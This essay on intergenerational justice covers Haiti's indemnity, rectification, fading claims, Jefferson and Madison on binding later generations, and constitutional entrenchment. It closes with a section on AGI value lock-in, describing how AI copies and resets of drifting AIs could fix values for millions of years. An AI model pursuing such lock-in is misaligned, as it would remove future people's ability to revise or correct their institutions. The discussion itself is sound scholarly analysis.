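Haiti paid for its freedom after winning it in war. In 1825, King Charles X of France sent warships to Port-au-Prince with an offer to recognise Haiti's independence if it paid 150 million francs to compensate former colonists, including for the loss of their slaves, and halved its customs duties on French trade. To pay the first instalment of 30 million francs, Haiti borrowed that amount from French bankers, who kept 6 million as their commission.

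France reduced the total in 1838, but the payments and loans still took money out of Haiti for generations. In *The Ransom* (2022), *New York Times* reporters calculated that Haiti had paid former slaveholders, their heirs and the first lenders 112 million francs over about 64 years, or roughly $560 million in today's money.

Haiti's total loss is harder to estimate. The newspaper estimated that if the money had stayed in Haiti and grown at the same rate as its actual economy, it would have added about $21 billion over time. If Haiti without the debt had grown as fast as its Latin American neighbours, the loss would be about $115 billion. Both calculations use the same payment records and differ only in what they assume would have happened without the debt.

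### Nozick's third principle

The same difficulty affects a well-known defence of private property. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that whether people are entitled to what they hold depends on how they came to hold it, and not on how equal or useful the overall pattern is. His theory has three principles:

- *Justice in acquisition* covers how people may come to own things that nobody owned before.
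- *Justice in transfer* covers how they may pass those things on, for example by sale or gift.
- *Rectification* covers what to do when somebody has broken either of the other two.

On Nozick's theory, a farmer is entitled to her field if its first owner acquired it justly and each later owner received it justly from the one before. A single theft breaks this chain, even if everyone has behaved honestly since. Very little land has a history free of conquest, fraud or expulsion, so on this theory most present titles depend on the third principle, which covers the rectification of past injustice.

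Nozick only sketched how rectification would work. People would use what is known about the injustice and its effects to estimate what everyone would hold if it had never happened, then adjust actual holdings to match. Suppose soldiers drove a family off a field in 1850. To apply the principle, somebody must work out whether the family would have kept the field, sold it or lost it to creditors, and what each buyer would then have done. After a few steps, the estimate involves people who would have been born only if the injustice had not happened.

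Nozick saw the problem and suggested that victims of injustice and their descendants are probably concentrated among the worst-off, so a society might use a rough rule that makes its worst-off group as well off as possible. Although he famously compared taxes on earnings to forced labour, he also conceded that nobody can use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments unless it is clear that rectification could not justify it.

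One libertarian reply puts the burden of proof on whoever challenges a property title. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), the economist Murray Rothbard held that stolen land should go back to the victim or the victim's heirs, but that an innocent possessor may keep it if nobody can identify them. Courts need a rule like this, because otherwise no one could safely buy a house. But the rule most favors wrongdoers who made their victims' heirs hard to identify. Enslavers separated families and often recorded people by first name only, so their victims' descendants are among the least able to prove a line of inheritance.

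### Whether claims fade

Some philosophers think that many old claims are weaker than they look, apart from any problems of evidence. George Sher argued in *Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights* (1981) that compensation should give a person what she would have had without the wrong, except for the part that depends on things she would have had to do herself. He considered an applicant whom a law school rejects out of prejudice. Without that prejudice she might have become a rich lawyer, but only after years of work that she never did. She has a claim to the lost opportunity, and a much weaker one to a lawyer's full income.

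Each generation adds more choices about how to calculate what is owed for an old wrong. Suppose that half of what people have comes from what their parents had, and half from what they do themselves. If somebody steals 800 from a farmer, her child has a claim to 400 and her grandchild to 200. After six generations, or about 180 years, the claim is down to 12.50. If the thief's heirs instead owe the original sum with 3% interest, they owe about 164,000 after the same 180 years. Both figures rest on an intelligible idea of what compensation is for, and better historical records would not help anyone choose between them.

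In *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), Jeremy Waldron raised a further doubt about reconstructing what would have happened. He asked what a Māori group would have done with land that settlers wrongfully took in 1865. The group might have kept it, or sold it at a fair price to the first honest buyer. He thought even a good prediction would be a strange basis for title to the land, because a choice matters when people actually make it, and the group never had the chance.

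Waldron's main argument is that a change in circumstances can make an unjust holding just. In his example, several groups live on a dry plain, each with its own waterhole and plenty to drink. One group wrongly starts taking water from another's hole. Then a drought dries up every hole but that one. Its owners may no longer keep the others out, so the intruders now have a right to drink there. Waldron calls this supersession. The earlier intrusion was still wrong, but ending it is no longer the way to put that wrong right. He thought something similar may have happened in countries where settlers took land from a small population and millions of people with nowhere else to go now live on it.

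Waldron's argument supports present landholders less than they might hope. The drought entitles the intruders to only a share of the water. The argument replaces claims based on the past with the demands of present justice, which may require current owners to give up a good deal. Waldron also accepted that some claims persist, especially where a place such as a burial ground has stayed central to a people's life. A more awkward problem for the argument is that the wrongdoers may have caused the change of circumstances. If the intruders had drained the other waterholes themselves, their new need would be a poor reason to let them stay.

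Another objection to some descendants' claims is that they would not exist without the wrong. Their ancestors would have met different people and had different children, so it seems odd to claim that the wrong made these particular people worse off. In work from the 2000s, Bernard Boxill and Sher replied that whoever wronged the first victim owed her compensation, and by failing to pay also harmed her children, who were already alive and grew up poorer. The same then happened to the grandchildren. On this view, a living claimant's grievance is about a debt that somebody failed to pay during her own or her parents' lifetime, so the age of the original wrong matters less than Sher's earlier argument suggested.

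### The reward for holding out

If claims weaken with time, people who hold something unjustly have a reason to stall. Suppose the claim to a stolen field expires after fifty years, and each year there is a 2% chance that a court orders its return. The holder then has a 36% chance of keeping the field for good, and keeps the harvests in the meantime either way. If changed circumstances can supersede a claim, holders have a similar incentive to bring in settlers and build towns, since each new household makes it harder to justify returning the land.

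Waldron recognised that fading claims create this incentive. The incentive doesn't show that he or Sher is wrong about who is entitled to what today, because a true principle can have bad effects when people know about it. But courts can limit those effects by charging the holder rent for every year of delay, or by pausing the limitation period while victims have no way to sue. Ordinary limitation periods are based on the assumption that an owner could have gone to court and didn't, but people under colonial rule or slavery mostly could not.

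The Oneida land cases show how courts can give a wrongdoer an incentive to delay. In 1795, New York State bought land from the Oneida Indian Nation without the federal approval that the law required. For most of the next two centuries, no court would hear the Oneidas' complaint. The Supreme Court allowed them to sue for damages in 1985. But in *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005), it refused to let them regain sovereignty over parcels they had bought back on the open market, citing the long delay and the changes other people had made to the area. The ruling was partly fair, since residents had relied on the existing government for generations, but the state benefited from a delay that was largely not the Oneidas' fault.

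### What repeal can no longer reach

In the earlier calculation, a bad rule caused a loss of 10, the chance that a later council would undo it was *r*, and undoing it removed the whole loss. Suppose instead that undoing it removes only a share *s* of the loss, because some victims have died and others cannot prove what they lost. The expected loss from a bad rule is then 10 × (1 − *rs*), so adopting the rule now is better than waiting only if the council's confidence that the rule is good exceeds 1 − 0.2/(1 − *rs*).

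With *r* at 0.75, the council needs a confidence of only 0.2 if repair is complete, 0.68 if repair makes up half of the loss, and 0.78 if it makes up a tenth. The last figure is almost as high as the 0.8 the council would need for a rule that nobody could undo. So even a council that is sure its successors will repeal an unjust rule should ask what those successors could do for the people the rule had already hurt.

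An arrangement deserves special care when it is founded, because wrongs are harder to put right later. Before a council grants away a field, it can ask who uses the land, and it doesn't have to work out what would have happened without the grant. Sixty years later, answering the same question may need a commission, which may have to choose between the victims' grandchildren and a family that paid full price for the land. A remedy also shrinks with each year of delay, so the people responsible for an existing wrong have a strong reason to begin now.

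### Corrections that came late

Late remedies sometimes work, generally by giving up on trying to restore exactly what each person lost. In 1988, Congress apologised for interning about 120,000 Japanese Americans during the Second World War and gave each survivor $20,000, without requiring proof of what they would have earned. About 82,000 people received the money, but those who had died before 1988 received nothing.

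South Africa attempted restitution on a much larger scale. Its Restitution of Land Rights Act of 1994 let people claim land, or compensation for it, if they or their forebears had lost it through racially discriminatory laws or practices after 19 June 1913. The Natives Land Act of that date had confined black land ownership to about 7% of the country. People lodged roughly 80,000 claims by the deadline at the end of 1998. By the government's count, the program had awarded about 3.5 million hectares and benefited about two million people by 2018. Most settled claims were for urban land, and most urban claimants chose cash, often at a standard rate.

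South Africa's land restitution gave many families a real remedy, and it shows that a state can handle old claims in large numbers. But colonists had taken most of the land before 1913, so the 1913 cut-off date for claims excluded most of the original wrong. The land awarded amounts to about 3% of the country's area. In 2017, a panel led by former president Kgalema Motlanthe estimated that even the remaining claims from the 1990s would take another 35 years to settle at the pace of the time.

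New Zealand's settlement with Ngāi Tahu, the main Māori tribe of the South Island, had better conditions. The Crown had bought most of the island in the mid-nineteenth century for very small sums and failed to set aside the reserves it had promised. Ngāi Tahu protested continually from the 1840s. In 1998, the Crown apologised, returned some important places and paid NZ$170 million, which the tribe considered a small fraction of its loss. Investments and later top-up payments have since increased the tribe's assets to well over NZ$1 billion.

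This claim did not face several of the usual obstacles. The claimant was the same tribe that had signed the deeds, so nobody had to trace thousands of heirs or ask whether those heirs would have existed without the wrong. The deeds survived, and the Crown still owned land it could return without evicting anyone. Sher's argument is also weaker when the wronged group still exists and can receive the payment.

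Haiti's claim has most of these advantages too. Both states still exist, and their archives record many of the payments. In 2003, President Jean-Bertrand Aristide asked France for about $21.7 billion, and France refused. In April 2025, on the 200th anniversary of the indemnity, President Emmanuel Macron announced a joint commission of French and Haitian historians to study it, but he did not promise to pay anything back.

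## May one generation bind the next?

Haitians born long after 1825 were still paying for an agreement with France that they had no part in making. France used warships to obtain it, which is reason enough to condemn it. But suppose Haiti's government had borrowed the money freely and spent it on itself. Prudence would not have stopped the government, because later generations would have been the ones to regret the loan. If the government did wrong in that case, it wronged those generations, and it owed them a justification in addition to being cautious for its own sake.

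### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789, while he was the American minister in Paris, Thomas Jefferson wrote in a letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, that one generation has no right to bind another. He believed that nobody in Europe or America had yet raised the question.

He started from a principle he thought self-evident, that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use a thing and take what it produces without owning it. When a farmer dies, her field goes back to society, and her children or creditors receive it only because society's laws give it to them. So she has no natural right to burden the field with debts that outlast her. If she had that right, she could spend the produce of several generations in her own lifetime, and the land would belong to the dead.

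To apply this to a whole society, Jefferson imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could borrow for 34 years, at 22 for 33 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he set the limit at the point when most adults alive at the time of the loan would be dead. He calculated this from the naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at which 23,994 people had died. A society with 23,994 births a year, whose members died at those ages, would always contain 348,417 people over 21. Half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

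One of Jefferson's examples was a loan from Genoa that carried no interest for 19 years and 12⅝% a year forever after. (A 5% loan would require about the same annual payments if its interest compounded unpaid for 19 years.) The borrowers could spend the money on food and drink and leave all the payments to their successors. Jefferson thought the successors would owe nothing. He said constitutions and ordinary laws likewise expire after 19 years, and that enforcing them longer is an act of force and not of right.

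The 19-year term is less natural than the arithmetic makes it seem. Suppose 60% of adults vote for a law, and adults die at a steady pace, so that half have died after 18 years and 8 months. After about six years, the law's original supporters make up only half of the electorate. Only a law that every adult had supported would last the full term on its original supporters' votes. And someone who turns 21 the day after the vote never consented to the law but must live under it for 19 years.

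Jefferson's number matters less than his argument that the power to repeal a law does not leave the next generation as free as an expiry date would. The two would be equivalent, he argued, only if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, which no form of government allows. The people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribes and private interests also obstruct the majority. A law that can formally be repealed may therefore bind people almost as tightly as one that cannot. This is the same point as the warning that a council can overestimate *r*, its chance of undoing a bad rule, except that Jefferson was concerned with what people are owed.

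Jefferson also accepted a harsh consequence for property. If someone bought a perpetual monopoly or hereditary office in good faith, the seller had no right to sell it, and compensating the buyer was a matter of generosity. That seems unfair to the buyer of Tullock's taxi licence, who paid 2,000 under the law of her day. It would be fair to a buyer who had known the rule in advance, because she would have paid less. Jefferson saw this in the case of public debt, and wanted France to write the limit into its new constitution so that lenders would be on their guard.

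### Madison's reply

In his February 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison called the idea a great one but explained why most of it would not work.

Madison's first objection was that the living owe something for what the dead leave behind. They may have a natural title to the earth in its natural state, but they also inherit drained fields, roads and harbours. A generation may also borrow to repel an invasion that would have harmed its descendants for centuries. Madison thought the debt from the American Revolution was incurred mainly for the benefit of posterity, and that 19 years might be too short a time to repay it. He proposed that obligations could pass from one generation to the next as long as the burdens did not exceed the benefits.

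Madison's rule is better than Jefferson's for money. If a town sells a field and spends the money on a festival, its grandchildren bear the loss and get none of the gain. If it spends the money on a reservoir that will last a century, they may gain more than they lose. The rule is still demanding, and Madison remarked that few of the burdens nations had placed on their descendants would meet it. It also gives no definite answer when the burden is a loss of political rights, which has no agreed monetary value, and the generation that weighs the loss against the benefits is the one that profits.

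Madison's second objection was that expiry would be dangerous. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws. If those laws lapsed every 19 years, land would lose value as the date approached, and people who wanted to keep the old distribution of property would fight those who wanted a new one. Jefferson had argued that bad laws are hard to repeal, and Madison replied that the same obstacles would make good laws just as hard to renew. If factions can block half of all the votes a society needs, half of the bad laws survive when laws last until repealed, and half of the good ones disappear when laws lapse unless renewed. Which is worse depends on how many laws are good and how much harm a lapse would do. A lapsed tax privilege harms hardly anyone except its holder, but a lapsed land register could harm everybody.

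He also relied on tacit assent, the idea that people accept a constitution or law if they do not express dissent. Even majority rule, he argued, depends on it. A majority can bind people only because they once agreed to majority rule, and without tacit assent, each new citizen would have to give that agreement expressly on coming of age.

Tacit assent is least convincing as a justification for laws that are hard to repeal, which are the laws that most need one. Silence is some evidence of agreement when a person could easily have objected and might have changed something by doing so. In his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume compared citizens who cannot afford to leave their country to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. Staying aboard does not show that the man accepts the captain's authority, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea. The harder a law is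 to repeal, the less its opponents gain by speaking up, so their silence is weaker evidence that they agree. A government that has made a law nearly impossible to change therefore cannot justify it by pointing to the lack of opposition.

Madison agreed with Jefferson more than his objections suggest. He would have liked the new government to announce Jefferson's principle, to restrain the living from imposing unjust or unnecessary burdens on their successors, but he doubted that Congress would be interested.

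### Terms that a person could not promise to keep

The philosopher John Rawls gave a reason for caution that doesn't depend on who owns the earth. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position, or which generation they belonged to. Rawls argued that because these people know the agreement is final and perpetual, they cannot agree to terms that they would be unable to honour if things turned out badly for them. They also have to choose terms that will seem reasonable to their descendants, and people are more reluctant to take chances with their descendants' lives than with their own.

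Suppose 100 people are offered an arrangement that makes 99 of them better off by 10 and turns the last one into a serf, whose children will be serfs too. If being a serf is 500 worse than being free, the arrangement raises total welfare by 490. A person who thinks only about her average prospects should accept it. Rawls argues that accepting means promising to keep cooperating even if she turns out to be the serf, and that she can't make that promise in good faith.

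The economist John Harsanyi replied in 1975 that it is irrational to let the worst possible outcome decide everything. Someone who reasoned this way would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash. This is a strong objection to avoiding the worst outcome as a general rule, but it is weaker against the argument from finality. A person who takes the plane runs a small risk once, for herself, and does not have to keep consenting to the outcome. The serf and her children, who never took the gamble, have to live under the terms every day.

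Rawls was writing about the basic structure of a society, so his argument applies to arrangements that settle a person's standing for life, such as whether she may vote, own land or leave her employer. It has little bearing on speed limits or the width of railways. It covers these lifelong arrangements even when the law allows them to be reversed, because a person choosing without knowledge of her position would want to know what would actually happen to her. If she were told that serfs could petition the legislature every year, she would ask how many of those petitions had ever succeeded. She would not care whether a constitutional clause or a landowners' lobby had defeated the rest.

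### Why a minority accepts defeat

In the early 1980s, West Germans were divided over nuclear power and the deployment of American missiles. The political scientists Bernd Guggenberger and Claus Offe argued in a collection they edited, *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* (*At the Limits of Majority Democracy*, 1984), that majority rule loses much of its authority when a decision can't be reversed. People who lose a vote have reason to comply because they may win the next one and change the policy. But if today's majority builds reactors whose waste will stay dangerous for thousands of years, the losers can't undo that even if they win every later election.

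In *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, the legal theorist Jakob Hohnerlein (2024) calls it a core idea of democracy that today's minority can become tomorrow's majority. He cites the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who sees a vote as only a pause in a continuing discussion. Hohnerlein adds that people need the chance to revise laws within their own lifetimes, as well as from one generation to the next.

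This argument requires that the losers have a realistic chance of reversing the decision, which a legal power of repeal doesn't always give them. A later majority in West Germany could have closed the reactors by an ordinary statute, but it would still have had the waste. A small ethnic or religious minority, however, may have no prospect of becoming a majority, so the argument doesn't protect it even from a law that parliament could repeal tomorrow. Rawls's argument does protect such a group, because it depends on what happens to the person who does worst, not on whether she might win a later vote.

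Guggenberger and Offe's argument also doesn't show that irreversible decisions should need a larger majority. If 60% of voters want a reactor and the law requires 67%, the other 40% get their way, and they may cause lasting harm too, such as decades of smoke from coal. The argument gives a majority a reason to hesitate and to offer the losers something, but it doesn't give the minority a right to decide.

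### The case for binding

The usual defence of entrenchment is that majorities sometimes abuse their power. Cooter and Gilbert (2022), in *Public Law and Economics*, illustrate it with three voters and the use of peyote, a hallucinogenic plant, in Native American religious rituals. The first voter wants to ban religious use, the second would allow limited use, and the third feels strongly that it should be unlimited. Majority rule leads to limited use. But unlimited use would help the third voter more than it would hurt the other two combined, so it would be better for the group overall. If the law already allows unlimited religious use, requiring a unanimous vote to change it will protect the third voter.

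The trouble is that the same rule would protect a ban if the ban had come first. The first voter could then refuse every change, and the person who cared most would be worse off than under majority rule. Cooter and Gilbert state the general result plainly: entrenchment helps a minority with strong interests when the entrenched law favours it and harms the minority when the law does not. They mention Alabama's constitution of 1901, which required separate schools for white and Black children. The Supreme Court made that provision unenforceable in 1954, but it stayed in the text until 2022. (Formal entrenchment was not the only reason, since voters themselves rejected proposals to remove it in 2004 and 2012, after each became tangled in a dispute over whether children have a right to public education.)

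The argument for binding later generations is stronger when it concerns the rules of democracy. If a majority could cancel the next election or jail its critics, it could make all its other decisions irreversible too. An entrenched right to vote takes one option away from the present majority to keep many open for later ones. The reasons against binding successors support it in this case, because the rule protects their ability to correct mistakes.

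The third defence is precommitment. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the political theorist Jon Elster, made this the standard comparison for constitutions. On this view, a society that prevents ordinary majorities from restricting free speech is protecting itself from what it may want in a panic.

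By the time he wrote *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster had come to doubt the comparison with Ulysses, who bound himself for his own benefit. The people who write a constitution mostly bind others, including their political opponents and people not yet born, and they often do it for their own advantage. Elster also noted that constitutions tend to be written during revolutions and crises, so the founders may be acting from passion while their successors are calmer. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron had already objected that Ulysses knew in advance that his later wish would be a mistake, whereas citizens who disagree about abortion or property share no such knowledge. When one side writes its view into the constitution, it wins the argument by preventing it from continuing.

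Despite these doubts, precommitment can sometimes be justified. A legislature may know from experience that it prints money before elections, and all parties may prefer to hand the decision to a central bank. Their situation is fairly close to that of Ulysses, because they expect to be subject to the limit they accept and know what the temptation is. The resemblance is much weaker after a century, because everyone who accepted the limit is dead.

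### What a change in the law costs

Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, defends entrenchment on the basis of transition costs. Whenever a law changes, people have to make new plans, replace equipment and learn new rules, and these costs fall on winners and losers alike. This defence doesn't depend on there being a panic or a vulnerable minority.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 51 would gain 10 each from a new law and 49 would lose 10 each. Everyone would also bear 2 in transition costs. Each supporter gains 8 after those costs, so the 51 vote for the law and gain 408 in total. Each opponent loses 12, for a total of 588. The group therefore loses 180 overall, even though every voter considered her own transition costs and everyone had the same amount at stake before those costs.

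| Supporters out of 100 | Supporters' total gain | Opponents' total loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 408 | 588 | −180 |
| 60 | 480 | 480 | 0 |
| 67 | 536 | 396 | +140 |

With these figures, a 60% threshold would block exactly the changes that do more harm than good. In general, if each person gains or loses *g* and bears a transition cost of *c*, the right threshold is ½ + *c*/(2*g*). With *g* unchanged, the threshold rises to 75% if *c* is 5 and falls towards a bare majority as *c* approaches zero.

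This is a good argument for some inertia in the law, but it supports much less entrenchment than it first seems to. Most transition costs occur once, whereas a law's effects usually continue. If the 51 gained 10 *every year* and the 49 lost 10 every year, the new law would yield a net 20 a year and offset the one-time cost of 200 in ten years, ignoring discounting. People born later, who have no vote on the change, would then get the benefit without having borne the transition cost. The asymmetry is therefore a reason to avoid reversing laws after each election, but a poor reason to keep the same law for a century.

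The argument also applies equally to old laws and new ones, because adopting an arrangement has transition costs just as abandoning it does. If those costs are similar and 60% is the right threshold for abandoning an arrangement, it is also roughly the right threshold for adopting one. Gilbert's reasoning therefore doesn't support letting a bare majority adopt a policy and require two thirds to repeal it.

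Gilbert treats entrenchment as a second-best. If bargaining were easy, the 49 could offer each of the 51 a payment of 9 to drop the proposal. Each supporter would prefer 9 to 8, and the opponents would pay 459 in total to avoid losing 588. Groups of thousands can rarely arrange such a deal, so a supermajority rule may be useful. But nobody can bargain with people who don't yet exist. A future resident can't offer today's council anything to leave a field unsold, so the council has to consider her interests without being paid to.

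High transition costs are sometimes even a reason for less entrenchment. Reprogramming every cash register takes the same effort whether a sales tax rises by one point or ten, so a change with costs like these is worth making only if it is large. But *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* (2017) points out that entrenchment tends to allow only small changes. In Cooter and Gilbert's example, seven voters are spaced evenly along a line, with an outdated law at the first voter's position. Moving the law one, two or three steps towards the middle yields total benefits of 5, 8 and 9. If any change has a transition cost of 8.5, only the three-step change is worth making. But if six of the seven must agree, the second voter can block any move of two steps or more, because it would leave the law no closer to her than it was. The rule therefore permits only smaller moves, whose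 benefits are less than the transition cost.

### Slavery in the Constitution

The United States Constitution of 1787 used entrenchment to protect the slave trade. One clause barred Congress from prohibiting the import of enslaved people before 1808 and capped the import tax at ten dollars per person. Article V, which governs amendments, barred any amendment to that clause before the same date. For about twenty years, even the supermajorities that could change almost anything else in the Constitution could not end the trade nationally.

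Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia had said their states would not join the Union otherwise. Madison objected at the convention that twenty years would bring all the harm anyone could fear from an unlimited right to import slaves. South Carolina reopened its trade at the end of 1803, and ships brought roughly 40,000 captives there over the next four years. President Jefferson signed a ban in 1807 that took effect on the first day the Constitution allowed.

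The clause exposes a weakness in Jefferson's theory. It lasted almost exactly as long as the theory would have permitted, but when the right to import people expired in 1808, the people traders had already brought remained enslaved, as did their children. The generation whose consent Jefferson worried about did not include them, and he enslaved hundreds of people himself.

The argument from prudence would not have helped much either. It rests on option value, the benefit of waiting and learning when people may discover an error later. But several delegates denounced the slave trade during the debates, so the convention did not need more time to find out that it was wrong. The delegates entrenched it anyway, and the people who suffered it had no vote. Even if the delegates could have justified this to one another, they also owed those people a justification, and they had none to give.

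In 1861, after seven states had left the Union, Representative Thomas Corwin of Ohio sponsored a constitutional amendment to reassure the slave states that remained. It would have barred any future amendment giving Congress the power to abolish or interfere with slavery inside a state. Hardly anyone at the time thought Congress already had this power, so in practice the amendment would have blocked the only legal way to get it. The House passed it 133 to 65 and the Senate 24 to 12. In his first inaugural address, Abraham Lincoln said he had no objection to making the protection "express, and irrevocable".

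A few states ratified the Corwin Amendment before the Civil War made it moot, and in 1865 the country adopted the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. The Corwin Amendment might not have prevented this, because later reformers might have repealed it first and then abolished slavery. But Hohnerlein notes that many legal orders assume that a ban on amendment also protects itself from repeal, and on that reading there would have been no legal route to abolition.

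The two measures also shared a rationale with better uses of entrenchment. Supporters of the Corwin Amendment wanted to keep the peace, protect a regional minority from a national majority, and assure people that the rules would not change. These are all standard arguments for entrenchment, and people can make them whether or not what they want to entrench is just.

### Clauses that nobody may amend

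West Germany's founders chose to bind later generations because of their own history. In March 1933, the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it, by a two-thirds majority that formally satisfied the constitution. The Basic Law of 1949 therefore forbids any amendment that affects certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Lawyers call such a provision an eternity clause.

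An eternity clause may not stop a constitution from being overthrown or replaced. In 1933, the government had already arrested many opposition deputies, and Nazi paramilitaries stood in the hall during the vote, so a stronger clause might have made little difference. Hohnerlein observes that no legal norm can rule out a revolution. Under its own terms, the Basic Law will cease to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. Some lawyers read this as a legal way around the eternity clause, although they disagree about what a new constitution would have to preserve. Several Latin American constitutions, such as Bolivia's and Colombia's, allow an assembly to replace them. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai argues in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017) that unamendable clauses limit the institutions that can amend a constitution, but not the people's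 power to make a new one.

Germany's clause and the Corwin Amendment are nearly identical in form, so the difference in their merits has to come from what they protect. Hohnerlein reaches the same conclusion about constitutional entrenchment in general. He rejects the common defence that constitutions deserve their special status because they come from broader agreement or more popular participation than ordinary laws. He argues that this defence would let founders entrench anything they liked, and that broad agreement in the past does not justify binding a majority that disagrees now. In his view, a constitution may limit majorities to ensure that the laws they pass can be justified to everyone.

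By this standard, guarantees of fair elections and of basic respect for individuals are the easiest to defend. Cultural traditions and economic policies are much harder to defend, which is a reason not to entrench a national religion, a balanced budget or a particular system of property. A person who is outvoted on tax rates can try again next year, as long as she still has the right to vote.

This distinction is less clear than it sounds. Germany's clause also protects the division of the country into federal states, which is hard to describe as something every citizen is owed, though defenders would say that federalism makes it harder to seize central power. Words like "dignity" also have to be interpreted. That helps later generations, since judges can read an old phrase in a new way without an amendment. But Hohnerlein points out that it leaves the final decision with people whom voters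 cannot remove, and that no legislature can overrule a court that reads an eternity clause broadly. Judges may therefore entrench an application that half the country rejects, even if nearly everyone would accept the principle behind it.

A reasonable rule would allow an eternity clause only if the people bound by it would be less able to correct their institutions without it. This would permit a clause protecting elections but not one protecting slavery. Many other provisions would be protected only by a supermajority requirement or an ordinary statute.

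### Why police only the formal kind?

Levinson and Sachs ask why courts police legal rules that make repeal unlikely but mostly leave alone policies that have the same effect by changing who has power.

Levinson and Sachs describe three ways of doing this. A governing party can strengthen its allies or weaken its opponents. In 2011, Republicans in Wisconsin sharply restricted collective bargaining by public employees, whose unions helped fund and organise Democratic campaigns, and exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. A party can also change who belongs to the electorate, for example by speeding up or slowing down naturalisation. Or it can move decisions to a body that its opponents will not control. After losing the election of 1800, the Federalists created new judgeships and filled them with their supporters before Jefferson took office.

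Hohnerlein thinks the two cases differ because people who write a constitution bind later generations on purpose, whereas practical obstacles to repeal are a side effect of political decisions. But this doesn't fit the examples, since Roosevelt designed Social Security so that his opponents could not scrap it, and the Federalists also acted deliberately. Later people also have little reason to care about intention, since a town that can't afford to buy back its field is no better off if nobody planned that outcome.

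Levinson and Sachs consider three reasons for treating formal entrenchment so differently from other kinds: it may be more harmful, have fewer good uses, or just be easier to identify. They find none of these fully convincing. The last seems the best. A judge can see from a statute's text that repeal requires two thirds. To know that a pension scheme will be politically untouchable in forty years, she would have to predict elections, and she would often be wrong. The Federalists' efforts had mixed results. In 1802 Jefferson's party repealed their restrictive naturalisation law of 1798 and abolished the new judgeships, but John Marshall, whom the outgoing president had made chief justice, stayed in office until 1835.

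It makes sense for courts to concentrate on formal entrenchment because they can handle it well, but that doesn't mean legislators owe later people a stronger case only when they use formal devices. If only constitutional clauses needed a stronger case, politicians would switch to permit markets, contracts or appointments.

Extending the burden to everything that is hard to reverse would cover too much, because almost every policy builds up some support for itself. A school has teachers and parents who will defend it, but nobody thinks a town needs near-certainty before opening one. Levinson and Sachs doubt whether entrenchment has any clear boundary. A rule with a sharp threshold would therefore cover either too little or nearly everything.

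If the burden of justification varies with *r*, there is no need to draw the boundary. The burden depends on how likely later people are to be able to undo the arrangement if they come to reject it, whatever the obstacle, and on how badly they could fare under it in the meantime. A school raises little concern on either count, but a perpetual grant of the town's only water source raises serious concern on both, even if the council can legally buy it back. A legislator who replies that her successors can always repeal the law would have to show who could realistically do so and what they would have to give up.

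## Could values be locked in for longer than any institution has lasted?

People have eventually ended or changed even very old institutions. Slavery was legal in much of the world for thousands of years before abolitionists ended it. The monarchy of ancient Egypt lasted about three thousand years, with interruptions. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same values for at least millions of years. They defend this claim by examining what has brought down past regimes and whether AGI could prevent it.

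### What has ended past regimes

When rulers die, their successors may want something different. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues also cite, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age, apparently because most dictators lose power in some other way first.

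Values also drift between generations, even where no single ruler's death matters much. The voters who adopt a constitution are nearly all dead within a century, and the people who replace them grew up in different conditions.

Many governments fall to coups and revolts, often because the people they rely on stop obeying. A ruler who wants to arrest a million protesters needs soldiers and police who are willing to do it.

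Foreign armies have ended regimes that were secure at home. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also change a society without fighting. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853, and Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

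New technology can change which values succeed. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

### How AGI could remove these causes

A written constitution preserves its drafters' words but very little of what they would have thought about new cases. With AGI, an institution's founders could store a whole mind, such as an emulation of a founder's brain or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with them. Later officials could then ask it what the founders would have wanted.

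Stored data decays, so the institution would keep several copies. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year, independently of the others, and that the institution compares the copies every year and repairs any that differ from the majority. With three copies, the chance that most of them become corrupted in the same year is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000. With fifteen, the chance that this happens at least once in a million years is less than one in a million. The copies would have to be far apart, because a single fire could destroy all fifteen in the same building.

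Perfect storage doesn't guarantee stable values. An AI that runs a country has to keep learning, and what it learns may change what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest checking the working AIs against unaltered copies of the original:

1. When a difficult case comes up, the institution starts several fresh copies of the original AI, which have learned nothing since the founding.
2. It explains the case to each copy, presenting the facts and arguments in a different order each time.
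3. The copies compare their conclusions and can advise on how to brief further copies.
4. The institution resets or replaces any working AI that no longer follows the result.

MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the Constitution means.

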